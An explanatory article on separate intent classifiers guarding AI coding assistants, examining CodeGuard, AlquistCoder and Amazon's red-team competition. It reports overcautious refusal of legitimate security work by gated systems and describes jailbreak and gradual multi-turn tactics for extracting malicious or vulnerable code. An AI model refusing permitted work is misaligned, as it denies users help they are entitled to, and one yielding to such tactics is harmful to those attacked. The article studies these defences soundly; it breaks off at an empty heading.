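# Dual-model defences for AI coding assistants: a separate intent classifier in front of the code generator

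## What a separate intent gate is and what it is meant to stop

An AI coding assistant uses a large language model, the code generator, to write, complete, repair or explain software at a user's request. In many assistants, the same model also decides whether to help, and the developer relies on having trained it to refuse requests for, say, ransomware. Other assistants add an intent gate, a separate model or classifier whose only job is to estimate what the user is trying to do. Its verdict determines what happens to the request.

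Developers first tried training the chat model itself to refuse. They fine-tuned it on examples of good answers, and then on human judgements about which of two answers was better, until it declined most harmful requests. This method is vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are ways of wording or staging a request so that a model gives what its developer trained it to refuse. Separate moderation models grew out of work on screening what people post online. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, described OpenAI's classifier for sexual and hateful content, violence, self-harm and harassment. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, argued that such tools made poor guards for a chat model because they did not distinguish a risky question from a risky answer, outsiders could neither change their policies nor retrain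 them, and they ran on small models. Llama Guard, which Meta released for anyone to download, is a language model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that judges users' prompts and the assistant's responses as two separate tasks. None of its six original harm categories dealt with software. A request for ransomware fitted, at best, under "criminal planning", where the examples were arson, kidnapping and theft.

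Coding tools have adopted gates unevenly. In *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined the open-source software of three coding agents, programs in which a model works on a task by itself, reading files and running commands. All three had some check on the agent's output but none on its input. However, examining this software would not reveal gates that providers run on their own servers, which is where the largest providers run theirs.

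### One request, step by step

In the simplest system, the gate receives the user's text before the generator receives anything, and scores how likely the request is to be harmful. Llama Guard, for example, is a language model trained to begin every verdict with "safe" or "unsafe". A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word before it produces one, so the probability of "unsafe" in that first position can serve as the score.

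If the score is below a threshold the operator set in advance, the request passes to the generator, which answers as it would without the gate. Otherwise, the gate flags the request, and the system either refuses or falls back to a less capable model.

*Proactive defense against LLM Jailbreak* (2025) describes a gate that refuses malicious queries. A language model infers the intent behind the query, writes out its reasons and votes several times on whether it is malicious. If neither verdict leads by at least two votes, the query goes through another round along with the competing reasons. If the verdict is malicious, the user gets a refusal and the guarded model never receives the query.

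A gate's performance has two measures: the detection rate, which is the share of harmful requests it flags, and the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless requests it flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging a request raises both rates. An operator can therefore lower the threshold to miss fewer harmful requests, but this flags more harmless ones, and raising it does the reverse. Reducing both errors takes a better gate.

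Neither number measures how often an attacker succeeds, because a request that gets past the gate still has to get past the generator's own refusal training. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that obtain the harmful output the attacker wanted, measures the whole system. Suppose a gate misses 5% of harmful requests and the generator, on its own, would comply with 20% of harmful requests. If these failures were independent, 1% of attempts would succeed. They probably are not, since wording that misleads one model may well mislead the other, so the true rate could be as high as 5%.

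### Malicious code and vulnerable code

A coding assistant can do harm by writing malicious code or vulnerable code. Malicious code is software meant to do harm, while vulnerable code is ordinary software, such as a login page, with a flaw that an attacker could exploit. *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026) distinguishes requests for malicious code from requests for information about it by whether the user wants runnable software or explanatory text.

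Amazon's 2025 competition for university teams tested for both harms. Five teams built automated attackers and five built safe assistants around the same code generator, a model with 8 billion parameters (Sahai, Goyal and colleagues, 2025, *Amazon Nova AI Challenge*). Attackers scored by getting an assistant to produce vulnerable Python code or help with a cyberattack. The organisers checked the assistant's answers for vulnerable code with a static analyser, which inspects code without running it. For malicious help, three security experts judged the intent of the request. If the intent was malicious and the assistant replied with any code, the attack counted as a success, even if the code was harmless.

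An intent gate helps mainly against malicious code, because the evidence of that harm lies largely in the request, whereas the evidence of vulnerable code lies in the answer. Someone who asks for a login page and receives a flawed one had a harmless purpose, so even a gate that judged intent perfectly would let the request through. Sahai and colleagues note that a model guarding against vulnerable code need not learn which requests to deflect. It has to write code that is both correct and secure. Peng, Zhao and colleagues, who describe one of the competing assistants in *SECURELION*, point out that secure and vulnerable versions of a program may differ by a few characters. They added a separate model that rewrites flawed code after the generator has produced it. It cut the frequency of vulnerable code by 75.93%, while the assistant's performance on coding tasks with automatic tests fell by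 3.89%.

The competition's results fit this division. Between the first and third tournaments, each of 5,000 conversations, the number in which an attacker obtained malicious help fell from 587 to 178, while the number that produced vulnerable code rose slightly, from 967 to 1,039. Some of that difference arose because attackers moved their effort towards vulnerable code, the easier target. The experts also checked for malicious help only in conversations where the analyser had found no flaw, so those counts are too low. Even so, the defending teams made far more progress against malicious help, the harm that depends on intent.

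The division is not exact. A person can ask for flawed code on purpose, to plant it in someone else's project or to set an exercise for a class. Many requests are also dual-use, meaning that they serve both defenders and attackers. The standard example is finding the flaws in a program, since the owner who wants to repair them and the intruder who wants to exploit them may type the same sentence. Similarly, Peng and colleagues describe a request for code to overwhelm a server that closely resembles a legitimate request for code that sends many network requests at once. A gate's only input is the text of the request, which is sometimes not enough to determine intent.

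### Where designs differ

Intent gates differ in what they read, how large they are relative to the generator, whether they share its weights (trained parameters), and what happens when they flag something.

An input classifier reads only what the user sends. It is quick, and it can stop a request before the generator starts processing it. Some input classifiers read only the latest message, but the analyser in *Proactive defense against LLM Jailbreak* reads the full conversation because a malicious purpose may emerge gradually. An output classifier is a separate model that reads the generator's answer before or while the user receives it. Kim and colleagues observe that output checks can catch harm that was not evident in the request, but take more time and computation because they must wait for the answer and then process more text. Peng and colleagues kept the user's request away from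 their output guard so that manipulative wording could not influence it directly, and they credit the guard with a further 34.29% cut in malicious responses. An exchange classifier reads the request and answer together.

Intent gates range widely in size. *Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors* (2026) puts Meta's Prompt Guard 2, a detector of jailbreaks and planted instructions, at about 86 million parameters, roughly a ninetieth of the size of the generator in Amazon's competition. The competition's rules capped all auxiliary models at 800 million parameters combined, a tenth of the generator's size, so that no team could win by adding a much larger model to a weak one. According to Kim and colleagues, large language models are generally more effective gates than small classifiers and cope better with unfamiliar inputs, but they add delay. Even a short delay matters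 for an assistant that completes a line of code as the programmer types.

A gate and a generator can share weights to different degrees. Llama Guard is a separate model that an operator can place in front of any generator. In *SECURELION*, the generator, output guard and code fixer all began as copies of the same 8-billion-parameter model, which the team then trained on different data. The rules allowed modified copies of the main model to run one after another. *PurpCode* (2025) has no separate gate, and its generator reasons about the safety of a request before answering. A gate that starts from the same base model as the generator has similar knowledge to draw on, but it may also have similar blind spots.

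A flag can trigger a refusal, which is the bluntest option, or a fallback, which is milder. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a graded scheme in which the gate outputs a policy category and a confidence along with its verdict. An application might automatically block a high-confidence case of cyber-abuse and send a less certain case in another category to a larger classifier or a human reviewer. In *AlquistCoder*, the system Kobza, Černý and colleagues built for Amazon's competition, the verdict determines which instructions the generator is given. The choice of response matters most to honest users, because it determines what they lose when the gate wrongly flags their requests.

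### The case for separation, and the main worry about it

Designers give several reasons for splitting the two jobs, and each is a claim that evidence could overturn.

One argument for a separate gate is that judging intent is a narrower task than writing code, so a modest model can learn it from relatively little data. Llama Guard lends this some support. Inan and colleagues labelled fewer than 14,000 prompts and responses, trained the model on three quarters of them on a single machine, and matched or beat the moderation tools of the day on two public benchmarks. Those benchmarks covered general content such as hate speech, though, and intent in a technical request may be harder to judge. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) trains classifiers to state the user's underlying intent in a sentence before giving a verdict, and reports that this improves safety classification.

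Designers also hope that a gate will be harder to mislead because it does not have to write the program. Training pushes a code generator towards completing engineering work, and *SpecCloak* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that phrasing a harmful request as routine engineering can weaken a model's refusal. However, the gate reads the same words and may be misled just as easily.

A simpler argument for a separate gate is that it is easier to maintain. Amazon's technical report on its Nova models (2025) describes separate input and output moderation models that supplement the main models' own safety training and let the company respond faster to new threats or to gaps in that training. Changing what a generator refuses means retraining it and checking that it still codes as well as before, whereas an operator can replace a gate overnight. Llama Guard may not even need retraining, because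 its policy is part of the text it reads, and Inan and colleagues report success with writing new policies into that text.

Finally, a gate should not reduce the generator's coding ability. Safety measures can make an assistant much less useful, and Amazon's organisers reduced the scores of defending teams accordingly. One team in the first tournament withstood 87.1% of attacks, but its usefulness score was only 74.66 out of 100, and the penalty reduced its final score to 27.06. A gate does not change the generator's weights, so every request that passes gets the same answer as it would without the gate. *CodeGuard* (2026) reports no loss of performance on legitimate tasks for a gate in programming courses. But a gate may still make the assistant less useful to people whose harmless requests it flags, and a fair test has to count them.

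The main worry about a separate classifier is that it may be less capable than the model it guards. A small classifier may misread an advanced question about memory corruption and rely on surface cues such as the word "exploit". The best measurement comes from chemistry, where *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports false positives on 26.05% of expert-level questions and 1.50% of easier ones, although larger classifiers generally did better. If the same pattern holds for code, the false positives will fall mostly on expert users, and operators will need larger classifiers as their generators improve. But a larger classifier won't help where the policy is vague about what counts as secure, and Kim and colleagues attribute false positives more to such unclear boundaries than to weak detectors.

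### What small error rates add up to

When harmful requests are rare, most of the requests flagged by a seemingly accurate gate can be harmless. Suppose that 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, and that the gate flags 95% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it flags 950 of the 1,000 harmful ones and 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones. Only about 9% of the 10,940 flagged requests are harmful.

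In general, if p is the share of requests that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, the share of flags that are right is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f).

The result depends heavily on p, which is determined by the users rather than the gate. If 1 request in 100 were harmful, about 49% of the same gate's flags would be right. On a test set that is half harmful and half harmless, 99% would be right, which is one reason a good benchmark result is weak evidence of how well a gate will perform in use. With harmful requests at 1 in 1,000, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.095% for half of the flags to be right. At the original rates, an operator who suspended every flagged account would mostly be suspending innocent people. Sending flagged requests to a weaker model does much less damage at the same error rates.

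Long sessions also make false alarms more likely. A coding agent may call its model hundreds of times in one job, and if the gate checks every call, each one could trigger a false alarm. With a false positive rate of 0.1% per call and independent errors, a harmless session of 200 calls has about an 18% chance of being flagged at least once (1 − 0.999^200). At 1% per call, the chance rises to about 87%. Keeping it to 1% per session would require a false positive rate of about one in 20,000 calls.

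It is doubtful that errors are independent across calls, because the calls in a session concern the same project, and a gate that misclassifies one is likely to misclassify others. For a given false positive rate per call, this clustering means that fewer sessions have any false positives, but those that do have several. A web designer might go months without one, while a network tester could get them every day.

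## CodeGuard: a request classifier for programming courses

*CodeGuard*, which researchers at three American universities published in February 2026, describes an intent gate for programming courses, a scheme for labelling student requests, and a dataset of 8,000 labelled examples. A false positive rate means little until someone has decided which requests are harmless, and in a course that depends on its rules. Those rules forbid many requests that would be unremarkable elsewhere. For example, asking for a program that reverses a list is cheating if that program is this week's graded exercise.

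### Three labels and twenty offences

The scheme sorts requests into three classes. Irrelevant requests have nothing to do with the course. Safe requests concern the course and seek clarification, a short example, comments on style or a partial outline. Unsafe requests also concern the course but seek complete answers to graded work, code that could destroy data or bypass security controls, or help with plagiarism and other conduct the institution prohibits. Two experienced instructors settled the definitions over three rounds of review. The team then compiled 20 kinds of unsafe request from the academic-integrity rules in 18 syllabuses at 12 universities.

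The list puts both cheating and crime under the label "unsafe". It includes ransomware and keyloggers (programs that secretly record what someone types), but also requests for help fixing a graded project. An instructor would presumably want to treat these very differently, but could not tell them apart from the label alone. A few of the examples are doubtful even by the scheme's own criteria. One, under copyright infringement, is a request for the Linux kernel's source code to study offline, although the kernel is free software that anyone may download and copy.

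Rules also vary between courses, since one instructor may welcome the debugging help that another forbids. CodeGuard's classifier, PromptShield, learned one merged version of the rules from its training examples. An instructor who disagreed with it would have to relabel examples and retrain the classifier, whereas Llama Guard takes its policy as text input. The retraining itself needs little compute, as the original run took 37 minutes on one graphics processor.

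### What the classifier's score means

PromptShield is an input classifier with 125 million parameters, built from RoBERTa, an older language model better suited to sorting text than writing it. It reads only the first 128 word fragments of a request, so it may miss a question that a student puts after a long pasted program.

The team took 3,000 irrelevant training prompts from general-purpose collections, after filtering out any that contained programming terms, and 3,000 safe prompts from collections of programming tasks. It found no collection of unsafe student requests, so it had two language models without the usual refusal training write 2,000 of them, 100 for each offence.

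On 1,000 test prompts that student annotators had checked by hand, PromptShield achieved an F1 score of 0.93. F1 combines precision, the share of prompts given a label that deserve it, with recall, the share of prompts deserving a label that receive it. A perfect classifier scores 1, and random guessing scored 0.33 on this test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.64 and GPT-4o scored 0.62. Llama Guard and a Google tool for detecting abusive comments both scored 0.60. RoBERTa scored 0.23 before the team trained it.

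This comparison favours PromptShield, which was trained on thousands of examples of these rules, while the chat models were given a description of the task and one example per class. Llama Guard was trained on harm categories that do not cover homework. A bigger problem is that PromptShield could have done well by recognising a prompt's source from its style. The unsafe prompts in both the training and test sets are machine-written, and the others come from elsewhere. No test used requests from students in a working course.

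The labels contain errors too. The annotators relabelled 23 of the 250 "unsafe" test prompts as safe. They checked only the test set. If the training set has the same error rate, about 9% of its unsafe examples are legitimate questions that the classifier was trained to flag.

*CodeGuard* gives no false positive rate, and its F1 score is consistent with a wide range of rates. Suppose that 0.93 were the score for the unsafe class alone, which has 227 prompts in the corrected test set. A classifier would get that score if it missed 30 of them and raised no false alarms, or if it caught all 227 and wrongly flagged 34 other prompts. If those 34 were all among the 401 safe requests, it would reject about one in twelve legitimate questions.

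The paper's abstract also states that CodeGuard reduces harmful or rule-breaking completions by 30–65%. In the body of the paper, however, 30–65% is PromptShield's lead in F1 over the other systems. The paper reports no count of such completions with the gate in front of a code generator, so readers cannot check the claimed reduction.

The evidence on legitimate work comes from a different design. For settings where a separate filter is impractical, the team trained code generators on the same dataset to answer safe prompts and give a fixed refusal to the rest. The generators' scores on four collections of programming exercises hardly changed, so they had evidently not begun to refuse plain exercises. This is only weak evidence of how PromptShield would treat a real student's borderline question.

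Some course tools control the answer instead of blocking the request. *CodeHelp* (2023) describes an assistant that helps students past a difficulty without giving them the solution. A class of 52 used it over 12 weeks. *EduGuard* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) combines approved course material with a choice of teaching strategy and checks on the answer. Its tutor still gave direct answers at a rate of 9.8% on a test of 600 queries, some of which deliberately pressed for the answer. Controlling the answer seems better suited to homework than blocking requests, because a student with a graded exercise may be entitled to a hint, and an input classifier can only pass or flag the request for one.

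### What five model judges agreed on

CodeGuard's annotators agreed on 97.6% of the test prompts. Researchers often cite such agreement as evidence that labels are sound, but here it may be high because the machine-written offending prompts tend to be easy to spot, for instance because they mention that the student will submit the result.

A larger example comes from malicious code. Young and Moody (2026), in *Code as a Weapon*, assembled 6,675 prompts from eight published collections, more than twice the 3,133 in their earlier *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation*. Five language models from different companies labelled each prompt with one word, CODE for a request for working software or KNOWLEDGE for a request for an explanation. A prompt received a label if at least three of the five models chose it. This method identified 4,748 requests for code and 1,923 for knowledge,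 and left four prompts undecided. The models were unanimous on 76.9% of the prompts.

Raw agreement can mislead, because judges who gave every prompt the same label without reading it would agree perfectly. Fleiss' kappa, a statistic for three or more judges, corrects for agreement by luck. In this bank, two judges picked at random gave a prompt the same label 90.4% of the time. But the judges answered CODE about 71% of the time, and two judges who guessed in those proportions would still agree on about 59% of prompts (0.71² + 0.29²). Kappa is the share of the remaining distance, from 59% to 100%, that the real judges covered:

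κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e) = (0.904 − 0.588) / (1 − 0.588) ≈ 0.767,

where P_o is the observed agreement and P_e the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than guessing. By a common convention, values from 0.61 to 0.80 count as "substantial".

Kappa is sensitive to the mix of prompts. In one of the eight collections, all 320 prompts received the final label CODE and pairs of judges agreed 98.9% of the time, yet kappa was slightly below zero. When nearly everything has the same label, judges would agree almost perfectly by chance, which leaves little room for agreement above chance. The same thing happened in three other collections, and for all four Young and Moody recommend relying on the raw agreement.

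Young and Moody also compared the new labels with those from their first release, in which a different panel had judged 3,133 of the same prompts. The two panels chose the same label for 94.45% of them. Young and Moody say that the panels had no judge in common, but Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-Next appears in both lists. The result is still good evidence that models can reliably tell a request for software from a request for an explanation.

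This is not evidence that the judge models can tell harmful intent from harmless intent. Every prompt came from a collection built to test for harmful output, and the judges had no option for "harmless". Under the same instructions, a request for a program that sorts names would be CODE, just like a request for ransomware. Young and Moody also have not yet compared the models' labels with human ones, but plan to.

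About a fifth of the bank, 1,377 prompts, comes from *Scam2Prompt* (2025). People checked that these prompts read as ordinary requests from developers. The harm arises in the answer, when a code generator inserts the address of a scam website. Young and Moody's companion review, *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), notes that the labels come from automated checks on those addresses and that the prompts never state a malicious purpose. A gate that let them through would be right about the developer's intent, but a detection rate calculated on the whole bank would count each of them as a miss.

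When people do judge intent, they agree less. For *Paved with True Intents*, annotators read a prompt, wrote down what they thought the user wanted and decided whether it was harmful. Cohen's kappa was 0.55 on the prompts that more than one person judged, and the annotators' verdicts matched the source dataset's labels for only 72% of prompts. Ordinary coding requests would probably produce more agreement, because the study used prompts on general subjects, chosen because an automatic classifier was unsure about them. But an operator needs a good classifier for the difficult prompts.

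Benchmarks can also look cleaner than the real task because their makers remove questions that experts disagree about, which real users still send. In *Same Request, Different Boundary*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026) had three security experts review 300 real questions from a public forum, and kept 150 on which all three agreed. Fifty of those form a separate class of ambiguous requests, where the experts agreed that the purpose or the permission was unclear.

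### When the words are the same

Some disagreement would remain even with perfect annotators, because honest and dishonest people can send the same text. For example, some of CodeGuard's safe prompts come from a collection of assignments written by university instructors. A student who pasted in such an assignment without mentioning that it was for credit would send much the same text as the prompts PromptShield learned to classify as safe.

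Suppose that 100 people send a gate an identical sentence, and one of them means harm. If the gate reads only the sentence and applies a fixed threshold, it must flag all of them or none. Its detection rate on that sentence equals its false positive rate, and a larger or better-trained gate would do no better. The operator can only decide how to treat the sentence. If a share p of the senders mean harm, an answer to one of them adds harm H, and a refusal costs an honest sender B, then refusing everyone is worthwhile only if

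pH > (1 − p)B.

If one in 100 people sending a request is malicious, refusing it is justified only if answering that person would do more than 99 times as much harm as refusing a legitimate user. That may well be true of ransomware, but it almost certainly isn't true of an explanation already in textbooks.

Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) propose similar labels in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*. They hold that a request alone does not reliably reveal intent, so their experts ignored any stated purpose. The experts rated how much of an attack the answer would carry out, how much harm could follow, how much expertise the answer would supply, how much it would help defenders, and how often legitimate users make such requests. These ratings also need judgement, and Linder and colleagues call the estimates of legitimate use highly subjective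 and recommend replacing them with data.

They ignore a stated purpose because a malicious user can lie about it. They found that three leading models refused one request but complied with another that asked for the same actions after a different introduction. Yang and colleagues recorded the words "my server" as a claim of permission, not as proof of it. However, distrusting such claims can also block legitimate users. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 requests from students defending computer systems in an official competition, so all the requests were legitimate. Three models from 2024 refused 21.8% of the requests that mentioned the user's authorisation or defensive role and 11.6% of those that did not. Removing the mention from the first group of requests lowered refusals to 13.7%. These were the models' own refusals, but a separate gate that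 learned to distrust such claims could make the same mistake.

Xu, Ying and colleagues likewise conclude in *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* (November 2026) that identical text cannot reveal a hidden difference in intent. They tested a language model as a filter and found that harmful requests resembling everyday questions generally got past it more often than those with obvious signs of manipulation. A second filter, instructed to look for one kind of disguise, blocked most requests of that kind, but they did not measure how many honest requests it would also block. They suggest that a model could give a limited explanation without the operational detail, or that a filter could use context such as the user's history, though they tested neither. Linder and colleagues would also allow more to users who have verified their identity.

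Xu and colleagues then asked 95 people whether a model should answer seven everyday questions that could serve a good or a bad purpose, after explaining the risks of answering and of refusing. More than half favoured answering a question about how scammers obtain personal information, and 14.7% favoured refusing. On a question about how hackers had broken into a website in the news, 23.2% favoured answering, 34.7% favoured refusing, and 42.1% were neutral or unsure.

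## AlquistCoder: a small classifier in front of an 8-billion-parameter code model

Kobza and colleagues at the Czech Technical University in Prague built AlquistCoder for the 2025 Amazon Nova AI Challenge. Besides passing or flagging a request, its classifier can label it "sensitive", which lets the request through but shortens the answer. This third verdict is useful for ambiguous requests, where neither passing nor flagging is a good choice. AlquistCoder also faced a harder test than CodeGuard did, because five rival teams built automated attackers to defeat it and the other four assistants.

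### The competition's rules

In each tournament, each attacking team held 200 conversations with each defending team's assistant. A conversation could contain up to five prompts and five answers, so attackers could approach their goal gradually. They saw only the assistants' answers. According to Sahai and colleagues, who organised the competition, Amazon built the 8-billion-parameter code generator specially for the event because attackers would soon have recognised a public model and could then have studied its weights. From the second tournament on, each attacking team also had 200 unscored conversations with each assistant beforehand to look for weaknesses.

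Besides capping auxiliary models at 800 million parameters, the rules gave an assistant 45 seconds to respond and required every answer to come from the code generator. A defender could therefore put a gate in front of the generator but could not let the gate answer in its place. The rules also barred defenders from using static analysers like the organisers' own.

To work out the penalty for lost usefulness, the organisers set short coding exercises, more realistic programming tasks and factual questions about security, and later added harmless prompts that the attacking teams had contributed. Some of the tasks put a harmless request after several malicious ones, to catch assistants that went on refusing. The organisers expressed each result as a percentage of the unmodified generator's result, capped it at 100 so that nobody could gain by improving the model's coding, and averaged the results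 into a usefulness score U. If an assistant withstood attack in D per cent of its conversations, its final score was

D × (U / 100)⁴.

Raising usefulness to the fourth power magnifies small losses. An assistant with a usefulness of 95 lost about 19% of its score, and one with a usefulness of 90 lost about 34%. If adding a gate lowered an assistant's usefulness from 100 to 98, the assistant would have to withstand nearly 87% of attacks to match the score it earned by withstanding 80% without the gate. A defending team therefore had good reason to set its gate to flag very little.

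### From request to answer

AlquistCoder consists of the code generator, an intent gate and an output classifier, with a small program passing messages between them. Both classifiers are fine-tuned copies of ModernBERT Large, a text-classification model like the RoBERTa behind CodeGuard's PromptShield. ModernBERT Large has about 395 million parameters, so two copies just fit under the competition's limit. Kobza and colleagues preferred it to two older models of this kind because it handles long texts efficiently and its original training data included a lot of programming material. Their gate accepts up to 8,192 word fragments, more than enough for the five prompts of a tournament conversation, while PromptShield accepts 128.

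When a prompt arrives, the gate reads all the user's messages so far, but none of the assistant's answers, and labels the request benign, sensitive or malicious. The label selects a system prompt, the standing instructions that the generator receives along with the conversation. The instructions for a benign request are to answer in full. For a sensitive request, they are to answer briefly and without detailed explanation, on the premise that short answers are harder to misuse. The team did not test this premise separately, and it is more convincing for explanations than for code, since a short program may be all an attacker needs.

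If the classifier labels a request malicious, the instructions tell the generator to write a polite refusal. The simplest gated systems never pass a flagged request to the generator, but AlquistCoder does, because the competition required the generator to write every answer. The refusal therefore depends on the generator following its instructions while it reads the malicious request, and no classifier checks the output before it goes to the user.

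The system does check code in its answers to benign and sensitive requests. The output classifier, with the help of some hand-written rules, judges whether the code is vulnerable. If it is, the generator rewrites it, following instructions that depend on the flaws identified. If the check identified no particular flaw, the generator receives a general list of precautions, such as validating input and keeping passwords out of the program. The system allows up to two rewrites (the organisers' account mentions only one) and sends the last one to the user without checking it again, which keeps the delay acceptable.

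The output classifier looks for vulnerable code, not malicious code. Carefully written ransomware could contain none of the flaws that the classifier detects. AlquistCoder relies on the gate and the generator's own training to defend against malicious code.

### How the team trained the gate

The team trained the gate on about 220,000 samples, most of them from a synthetic dataset about users' intentions. A smaller part came from user messages in the code generator's training data. To build the synthetic dataset, the team listed more than 700 topics, ranging from sorting algorithms to spyware, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write requests about them for code, code analysis or explanations. A language model then rewrote the requests to make their purpose harder to see. In a separate step, a language model labelled the requests using written guidelines, which the team revised until it could find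 no obvious errors. People also checked 200 random samples from each dataset, and the team regenerated the data if they found a problem. The team adapted this way of generating data from *Constitutional Classifiers*.

Many samples contained several messages, because a user can spread a harmful purpose over a conversation. The team strung unrelated requests together so that the gate would learn to detect a malicious request among harmless ones. It also wrote follow-up messages that referred to an earlier request without naming its subject. In the hardest samples, each message looked innocent alone and only the whole sequence revealed the harm. Sahai and colleagues report that attackers in the competition did better when they began with harmless requests and introduced the malicious purpose gradually.

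Leaving out the assistant's answers made these sequences much easier to produce, because a language model had to generate only the user's side of the conversation. The gate also has less text to process each time. But some requests make little sense without the answers. If a user asks for a change to "the second function", the gate's input wouldn't show what that function does.

Language models wrote and labelled most of these samples, so the gate learned to reproduce how a model applied the competition's guidelines. The team does not report how many samples had each label, or how often people disagreed with the labels they checked. These figures matter most for the "sensitive" label, which covers the requests people are most likely to disagree about.

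### What the gate caught

The gate rarely blocked harmless requests in the organisers' usefulness tests. It let through all of the short coding exercises, 98.5% of the realistic programming tasks and 99.7% of the security questions. It also blocked 95% of the requests from an attacker that the team had built with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The attacker either disguised a malicious request with a known technique or followed a five-step plan that a second copy of the model had written.

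By contrast, the gate blocked 14.5% of prompts from the tournaments, labelled another 4.5% sensitive and let the remaining 81% through as benign.

Kobza and colleagues concede that the 95% may be too optimistic, because their own attacker mostly made openly malicious requests. They argue that the 81% is largely appropriate because most of the tournament prompts were meant to elicit vulnerable code, and many looked like ordinary programming tasks that are easy to get wrong but can be done safely.

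The organisers' counts make this defence plausible. In the first tournament, 62% of successful attacks obtained vulnerable code and the rest obtained malicious help. In the second and third, the share of vulnerable code was 85%. Most of the change had happened by the second tournament, when only 237 conversations produced malicious help and 1,378 produced vulnerable code. Sahai and colleagues also observed that the share of attempted attacks aimed at vulnerable code rose in the second tournament and again in the third. Simple attacks that had worked in January 2025 often failed in the second tournament.

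The types of flaw also suggest why the gate had so few signs of bad intent to detect. The most common type in the third tournament was the resource leak, in which a program opens something such as a file or a connection and fails to close it. Command injection, in which a program lets outside input run as a command on the computer, was almost as common. A missing time limit on a network connection came fifth. Programmers make these mistakes even when no attacker is involved, and a request for a program that opens a file contains no sign of bad intent.

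However, the organisers' figures count successful attacks, whereas the gate's 14.5% is the share of all prompts that it blocked. This is not a detection rate, because nobody has published how many of the prompts were malicious. Suppose that every blocked prompt was malicious. The gate then caught nearly three quarters of the malicious prompts if they made up 20% of the total, but only 29% if they made up half. Having experts label a few hundred of the prompts would have settled the matter.

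The tournaments also show how much a measured attack success rate depends on the attacker. In the third tournament, one attacking team accounted for 529 of the 1,039 conversations that produced vulnerable code. Its success rate ranged from 38.5% to 83.5% across the five assistants, while the lowest-ranked attacker's ranged from 0% to 39.5%. An operator who tested an assistant only against the weaker attackers would have greatly overestimated its security. The published tables omit the teams' names, so AlquistCoder's own tournament scores are not public.

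The results are also harder to interpret because the defenders trained on attacks from earlier tournaments. Sahai and colleagues think this explains why the rankings changed so much between tournaments, since defenders were more likely to train against attacks that had succeeded more often. The assistants became more resistant to attacks similar to earlier ones, which is useful but is weaker evidence of how they would handle unfamiliar attacks.

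### With and without the classifiers

The team compared the complete system with the code generator alone on three tests from CyberSecEval 2, a collection of security tests from Meta. Two measure how often a model writes Python code in which the collection's checking tool finds no flaw. The model follows an instruction in one and continues an unfinished program in the other. The third test measures how often the model refuses legitimate requests for help with security tasks.

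| Test | Complete system | Generator alone |
|---|---|---|
| Secure code from an instruction | 94.01% | 92.59% |
| Secure code when continuing a program | 89.46% | 89.17% |
| Refusals of legitimate requests | 12.0% | 3.87% |

These percentages, and those the team lists for other models, are all consistent with tests of 351 coding prompts and 750 legitimate requests. If those were the sizes, the classifiers made the difference between secure and vulnerable code on five prompts in the first test and one in the second, which could easily be chance. At those sizes, they also raised the number of legitimate requests the system refused from 29 to 90.

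The comparison removes both classifiers at once, so it does not directly measure what each contributes, but the design gives a good indication. Only the gate can trigger a refusal, so it probably caused nearly all of the 61 additional refusals, and Kobza and colleagues also attribute them to it. The output classifier, which can only trigger a rewrite, probably accounts for most of any gain in security. The gate may contribute a little, since a refusal or a shortened answer has less room for flaws.

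The extra refusals are surprising, because the gate had wrongly flagged almost nothing in the organisers' tests. One likely reason is that the organisers' security questions were requests for information, such as what types of malware exist, whereas Meta's are requests for help with a task. The team suggests that the competition and the benchmark have different standards for acceptable requests. It also says it deliberately chose caution, and points out that models which rarely refuse legitimate requests also tend to help attackers. On Meta's test of offensive requests, GPT-4 complied with 28% and two versions of CodeLlama, Meta's coding model, with 45%. But GPT-4 refused only 4.13% of the legitimate requests, about a third of AlquistCoder's rate. An operator using this gate for professional security work would have to measure its false positive rate on that work, because the competition's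 figures would be badly misleading.

The comparison also omits how much malicious help the classifiers stop, which is the gate's purpose. It measures only how many false refusals they cause and how much they improve the security of the code. The generator was also trained to refuse malicious requests, and it might have refused many of those that the gate blocked. Without a test of the generator alone on the same malicious requests, the 95% doesn't show how much safer the gate made the system.

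### How much the generator's own training did

Most of AlquistCoder's protection against writing vulnerable code seems to come from how the generator was trained. Kobza and colleagues first fine-tuned it on about 700,000 examples of good answers, around 500,000 of them synthetic. They then used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt to make the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. They chose this method partly because examples of good answers alone do not teach a model what to avoid. In many of the 22,000 pairs, the worse answer was vulnerable code that the team's own model had written, or help with a malicious request, and the better one was a secure program or a refusal.

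The generator alone then produced secure code for 92.59% of Meta's instructions, compared with 62.68% for GPT-4. The team acknowledges that the comparison gives AlquistCoder an advantage, since GPT-4 is a general assistant not trained specifically for secure code. With the generator already above 92%, the output classifier had little left to correct.

The team's own tests show a similar improvement for the complete system. The share of secure answers rose from 42.8% for Amazon's unmodified generator to 91.2%, and the success rate of an automated attacker seeking vulnerable code fell from 38.8% to 9.2%. These tests used CodeGuru, the Amazon analyser that the team had also used to select and correct its training data and that the organisers used for scoring. The model could therefore have learned to avoid the flaws CodeGuru detects without avoiding other flaws equally well. The results on Meta's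 benchmark are better evidence because they come from a different checking tool.

Training also caused a problem that a separate gate could not solve. An earlier version of AlquistCoder refused 36.5% of harmless requests that followed malicious ones in the same conversation. The team had noticed these repeated refusals and wrote training pairs in which the better answer helped with the new request. The final version refused 1.7%. This matters to a user whose innocent question the gate has wrongly flagged, since the earlier version might have refused the next question too.

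### The output classifier's errors

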